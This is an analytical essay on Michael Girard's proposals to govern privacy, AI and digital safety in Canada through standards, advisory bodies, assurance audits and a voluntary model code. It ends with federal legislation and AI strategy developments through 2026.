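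Girard's proposal would strengthen the argument for free access to standards in Canada, because a standard would itself be law and no longer an attachment to a regulation. SDOs that depend on selling standards would need another source of income, and a government that orders standards would probably have to pay for them.

### The fear of deregulation

Some committee members saw standards mainly as a way to reduce red tape. A Conservative MP cited an industry estimate that regulation by all levels of government cost Canadian businesses $38.8 billion in 2020. Girard replied that his track would reduce the burden while keeping Canadians safe. Parm Bains, a Liberal, was more wary and recalled that British Columbia once had a ministry for deregulation. He described how speculators in the province's lightly regulated housing market resold purchase contracts month after month, adding $50,000 each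 time.

Vignola asked Girard about the suspicion that regulatory modernization means a return to "pure economic liberalism", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #124 for Government Operations and Estimates*. She did not think he was advocating this, and he agreed that he was not. He said he was concerned about the effect of digital technologies on people and democracies, and wanted standards to make these products safe for physical and mental health.

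For AI and face recognition, Girard's answer is convincing because the proposal would impose mandatory requirements where companies now face few specific rules. The worry about deregulation is better founded where standards would replace existing regulations, which is also where any savings would have to come from. Girard gave no estimate of those savings. He told the committee that everyday products "are not regulated. They are standardized and they're safe." But regulations cite thousands of these standards and provincial inspectors enforce them, so the safety record he relies on is the result of both standards and regulation.

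Girard's view of regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies try out rules under controlled conditions, also suggests that he wants more oversight. He read Treasury Board papers as reserving sandboxes for technologies not yet on the market. He thought this was unrealistic for a country that imports most of its technology, and urged regulators to use sandboxes after products such as a new social media platform or generative AI system had arrived.

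### The campaign to amend the Act

Jansa had made a similar case before Girard's paper appeared. In *How Standards will Modernize Canadian Regulatory Policy*, published by TheFutureEconomy.ca, he argued that slow rulemaking leaves consumers exposed and disproportionately harms domestic innovators. He wrote that the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom had mandated the effective use of standards decades ago. A February 2023 op-ed in The Hill Times, *Our regulatory stagnation is killing innovation*, drew on his article. Like Girard, Jansa had a professional interest in the outcome.

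On September 26, 2023, Senators Colin Deacon of Nova Scotia and Yuen Pau Woo of British Columbia hosted a briefing with CIGI at which Girard presented the paper to parliamentarians. The senators endorsed the call to modernize the Act in the press release that followed, *Canada Needs a New Approach to Digital Rule Making* (Woo and Deacon 2023). Woo said Canada was lagging its peers, and Deacon complained, "We regulate in decades, whereas technology now evolves in months."

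The government was considering a more modest change. The Act generally allows a regulator to incorporate its own documents only in a fixed edition, although it exempts accredited SDOs from this limit. In March 2023, the Government of Canada's *Minister Fortier invites Canadians to provide input on federal regulations* (2023) opened a consultation on giving certain internal documents the force of law without a regulatory change at each update. This would extend incorporation by reference, whereas Girard wanted a separate track that bypassed it. He told the committee in 2024 that he had met Anita Anand, then president of the Treasury Board, a couple of times. He said she liked the idea of incorporating standards by reference, which the law already permitted, but he did not say she supported a separate track.

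In September 2023, Girard made a separate proposal for a privacy advisory body, which did not depend on amending the Act. Deacon was still urging in December 2025 that the Act be amended to make the role of consensus-based standards explicit. As of June 17, 2026, Parliament had not made that change. The most recent amendments in force date from June 18, 2015, when the general power to incorporate documents by reference took effect.

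## 2023 to 2024: standards for privacy, AI and digital safety without a new law

Much of what Girard wanted did not depend on Parliament, unlike amending the Statutory Instruments Act. In September 2023 he published a plan for privacy regulators to use their existing powers to guide the writing of standards. In October 2024 he argued for a voluntary code of digital safety. Both proposals rely on an idea from 2022 about who should check AI systems.

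### How a voluntary privacy code became law

The privacy plan has a Canadian precedent. In the 1990s, Ontario's privacy commissioner and two officers from the Ontario and federal commissioners' offices joined industry, experts and consumers on a CSA privacy committee. In March 1996 the committee published the Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information as a National Standard. It set out ten principles for collecting, using, disclosing and protecting personal information, and outlined people's rights to see their information and have it corrected.

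CSA also tried to give organizations a way to show that they followed the code. It published a workbook, and a subsidiary offered three levels of recognition. The first only required an organization to declare that it intended to apply the code. The second required verification that it had applied the code to an acceptable standard, and the third was registration. According to Girard, no other country had yet attempted a voluntary compliance framework for privacy.

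Pressure then grew to make the code mandatory, and Parliament took the rare step of copying it into a schedule of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for business since 2001. This fixed the 1996 wording in the statute, so CSA could not change the law by issuing a new edition. Neither regulations nor official guidance mentioned the workbook and other supporting documents, so companies had binding principles but no officially recognized way to show they complied.

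Girard calls the code a success story, and it did succeed as a source of legal text. He also writes that few privacy compliance programs have succeeded in Canada in almost 30 years. He suggests that people will not invest time in a standard meant to become mandatory unless regulators take part from the start. The 1996 code does not fit this explanation well, because privacy officials helped write it. A better argument for giving regulators a continuing role is that CSA's compliance program had no official recognition after the code was written.

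### A standing body for privacy regulators

Girard proposed a privacy Regulatory Authority Advisory Body, a term the SCC has used since 2016 for committees of regulators that guide standards work in their field. Federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners and regulators would be its core members. In one version, they would share a council with industry, consumers, software developers and SDOs, and hold some sessions in private. In another, the body would include only regulators, who would ask SDOs and professional associations to consult everyone else.

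The body would start by identifying which standards regulators need and which already exist. There are many to sort through. In 2018 the SCC asked an advisory committee which international standards would help organizations comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The committee listed about 20 but warned that following them would not be enough to comply.

Where the body found a gap, it would ask an SDO to fill it. It would also advise on how auditors should check compliance. As with other standards, regulators could vote as members of the drafting committee, and each would later decide whether to adopt the standard. An adopted standard could go into a regulation or onto a list of recognized standards.

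Girard relies on that separate decision to protect the regulators' independence, and he points to safety regulators who already work this way. CSA created the Canadian Advisory Council on Electrical Safety, whose members come from industry, consumer groups and government. The chief electrical inspectors have their own committee within it, where they privately discuss the Canadian Electrical Code, counterfeit products and the need for new standards. Most provinces and territories then adopt a fixed edition of the code, sometimes with local amendments. A similar council of plumbing regulators, industry and certification bodies oversees a code that cites more than 100 standards. Its regulators also have a separate committee.

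These precedents show that regulators can influence a standard and remain free to reject it. Privacy commissioners differ from chief inspectors, who generally report directly to ministers and propose codes for them to adopt. Commissioners work at arm's length from ministers and mostly apply laws that others write. They also investigate complaints. If a commissioner endorsed a standard for consent forms and a customer later complained about a company that followed it, the company would argue that the commissioner had already approved its conduct. Commissioners could reduce this problem by stating publicly that compliance is evidence of care but does not settle a complaint.

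Girard acknowledges that the existing councils are not very open. Most run on loosely worded agreements and low-cost secretariats, and he says a search of regulators' websites would reveal little about them. He wants the privacy body to be more transparent. It is unclear whether regulators have set one up, and the existing councils publish so little that it could exist without appearing on regulators' websites.

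### Who would check AI

An AI standard is of limited use unless someone can check compliance with it. In *A Two-Track Approach for Trustworthy AI*, Girard (June 2022) proposed one method of checking compliance for AI in physical products and another for AI that interacts with people or delivers services.

Established certification bodies would test products against objective criteria. For example, a laboratory could measure whether the water in a heater with an AI controller ever exceeded a safe temperature. Services raise questions of values and ethics that cannot be settled by such a test, so Girard would adapt "assurance as a service", an accounting practice in which a professional examines an organization's claim about itself.

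Girard explained the practice more fully in his 2023 privacy paper. An organization makes a claim, a practitioner examines it, and a user relies on the result. If a bank said its loan-screening system met a fairness standard, a chartered accountant or engineer could collect evidence such as decision records and test results, compare it with the standard's criteria and report a conclusion. A 2019 international standard, ISO/IEC 17029, opened this work to such professions. It also lets a trade association run its own program, with rules on the evidence to gather and the qualifications auditors need.

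Assurance requires criteria that different practitioners can apply consistently, and "fair" is not yet such a criterion. Fairness could mean that the bank approves equal shares of applicants from each group, or that it makes mistakes equally often for each group. A system can pass one test and fail the other, so someone has to choose between them before the audit. If the standards committee chooses, an auditor can check whether the bank followed that choice, but not whether the choice was right. Bachrach's objection about unaccountable bodies therefore applies here too, though less strongly while the standard remains voluntary.

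Some goods would need both kinds of check. A laboratory can test a talking toy's battery and wiring, but judging what its chatbot tells a child requires different evidence. Auditors also have a conflict of interest if the company they audit pays them, as is usual in financial auditing. The 2022 brief discusses a new chartered profession for AI assurance. Professional duties and discipline might limit that conflict but would not remove it.

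### A building code for digital safety

By 2024 Girard thought that standards for individual technologies were arriving too late. In *Toward a Model Code for Digital Safety*, Girard (2024) noted that there was little standards work on platform transparency, content moderation or deepfakes. Attempts to create an international body for digital governance had failed, and the American, Chinese and European approaches to regulation were competing. He instead supported having a coalition with shared values write a voluntary model code, an idea the Digital Governance Council had begun to explore that year.

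Girard uses housing as an analogy. In the early twentieth century, most Canadian homes were unsanitary and unsafe. Indoor toilets, central heating, electricity and gas could improve them, but builders had no common rules for installing these systems. In 1937 the federal finance department asked the National Research Council to write a model building regulation for municipalities, and the first National Building Code followed in 1941.

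Girard finds a set of values in that code, including dignity, health, safety and reasonable cost. One objective is that people can get out of a burning building, and the requirements for fire detectors and hallway widths serve it.

The digital code would have the same structure. A task force with a secretariat would oversee it, with members from civil society, the professions, interested organizations and all levels of government except municipalities. One working group would define terms, and each of the others would write a module on one subject. An annex to each module would list approved standards, technical specifications and compliance programs. The groups would first review existing standards, and the task force would ask a standards development organization to write any that were missing. Girard expects the code to need hundreds of standards. The code would also refer to codes of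 conduct for new professions, such as data engineers, who would collect and grade data, and data comptrollers, who would manage access to it.

For the first modules, the council's members were considering digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems on which governments and companies can build services and exchange data. The G20 recognized a voluntary framework for it in 2023. Modules could cover sectors such as health and agriculture, or functions such as emergency response. Their drafters would have to rank the values involved, and Girard would put the needs and rights of users first. In a health module, that might mean putting a patient's ability to move medical records ahead of a hospital's preference for its own system.

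Later modules could deal with the technologies that do the most harm. For modules on digital platforms and social media, Girard draws on a 2020 report by the Forum on Information & Democracy, which made more than 200 recommendations. The platform module would cover transparency, content moderation and safe design. The social media module would set out the duties of account holders, ways to identify reliable sources, and measures against deepfakes and scams. He also suggests a module on generative AI but does not say what it would require.

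### What would make people follow it

Building codes are effective partly because governments adopt them and inspectors enforce them. The digital code would rely on contracts and certification, which differ from public enforcement in several ways:

| | Building code adopted by a province | Proposed digital safety code |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it binding | Regulation | A contract, if the parties include it |
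| Who checks | Public inspectors | The organization itself, its customer or an independent assessor |
| Result of a breach | Citation, fine or legal liability | Lost certification, and effects on contracts and operations |

Girard replies that a code can have an impact without being part of a regulation. He cites the International Code Council, an American organization that publishes voluntary building codes that industry, manufacturers, professional bodies and governments can adopt. This example doesn't separate the effect of voluntary adoption from the effect of law, because builders must follow a code once their city or state has adopted it.

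The 2023 paper offers better support for his argument. In 2019 the Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation, a federal housing agency, sought bids for a data archiving system. It required bidders to comply with ISO 27001, the international standard for information security management, although no law made the standard mandatory for archiving firms.

A voluntary code can therefore work where a powerful buyer insists on it. Governments could do this for digital public infrastructure, because they buy much of it. Girard's enforcement method is weakest for the social media modules, which are meant to address the greatest harms. People who use a free platform do not negotiate its terms, and a platform that never sought certification cannot lose it. Advertisers or schools might apply some pressure, but Girard does not propose an arrangement for this.

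The task force's membership adds to the problem. Girard's expected participants are likely to be officials who deliver public services or handle innovation and trade policy. Building codes, by contrast, involve the regulators who will later decide whether to adopt them. Including digital regulators from the start would make it easier to turn parts of the code into law, as happened with the 1996 privacy code.

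### Keeping pace with AI

New editions of model codes generally come out every five years, or every three for the electrical code, but AI services change much faster. A water heater stays much the same after a laboratory has certified it, while a company can replace the model behind a chatbot a few months after an audit. Girard says that organizations using such technologies will need ongoing monitoring and verification to keep their validation.

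The structure of a model code makes it somewhat easier to keep current. Its values should last for years, and the task force could update the annexes between editions, much as Health Canada updates its list for medical devices. SDOs can also revise standards for fast-moving technologies more than once a year. But consultation still takes time. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *New National Standard Proposed to Improve Transparency and Accountability for AI* (2026) announced a draft standard for AI in clinical care, and the public review alone ran from August 5 to October 5.

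How long a standard stays useful also depends on what it requires. A fixed set of test questions for a chatbot may be out of date before the next edition. A duty to monitor performance, record incidents and retest after each major update can outlast many models, and the clinical draft covers ongoing monitoring. But such duties leave the company and its auditor to decide whether the tests are good enough. Standards revised every year or two can probably govern how organizations manage AI, but they are less suited to specifying what a safe model must do.

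### What Ottawa has done since

When Girard wrote his privacy paper, the government was trying to legislate on privacy and AI through Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022. Its AI part, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce risks of harm and bias. As introduced, the act left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36*.

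The government has not revived the AI part. CPA Ontario, the province's accounting body, notes in its commentary *Canada's National AI Strategy* that the federal strategy of June 2026, "AI for All", does not mention a standalone AI law. The strategy relies instead on privacy and online safety laws, along with standards and certification.

In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the federal government made two commitments close to what Girard had sought. It committed to renewing funding for the SCC's AI program, to help shape global standards and support testing and certification based on them, and to a Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy products. The strategy sets aside $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute but gives no amount for the SCC's program. It also does not specify which standards certified products must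 meet or who will assess them.

The program was still in development that summer when the federal industry department (ISED) published a consultation paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*. The consultation closed on September 23, and the law firm Miller Thomson expects it could lead to legislation, regulation or mandatory standards.

Coutinho and Potts (2026), in *Building Trust through Governance*, argue that the strategy favours literacy and adoption over regulation, and describe private-sector self-regulation as ineffective. They cite a survey in which 75 percent of Canadians said AI needs better regulation. They would require an ethical impact assessment, using a UNESCO method, as part of the certification program. This would give assessors of AI services a set procedure, which Girard's second track lacks, for finding out whom a system affects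 and how.

On privacy, the government introduced Bill C-36 in June 2026. It would replace the privacy portions of PIPEDA, according to *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026), and so end the 1996 code's role in federal law. It would also give codes and certification a legal footing. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* explains that an organization could ask a division of a new federal commission to approve a code of practice. Gowling WLG adds that the code would have to provide substantially the same protection as the law, and that the division could also approve certification programs. Later regulations would set the criteria for certification, according to Fasken (2026).

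This would meet part of the need Girard identified, since companies would know that a regulator accepted their code. But the division would respond to applications, whereas his advisory body would decide which standards to request and would include the provinces. The two could coexist. Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* notes that the federal privacy commissioner would remain responsible only for the law covering government's own use of data. The new commission would therefore become the advisory body's natural federal member for standards aimed at business.

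Parliament has also begun to legislate on subjects that Girard assigned to the model code. By the summer of 2026 it had passed measures against non-consensual sexualized deepfakes and AI-enabled election misinformation, according to ISED. The same new commission would oversee both privacy and the proposed Digital Safety Act, Bill C-34. The model code was still at an early stage in October 2024, when the Digital Governance Council's members were finding out whether the first modules had enough support. It is unclear whether they have since written any.
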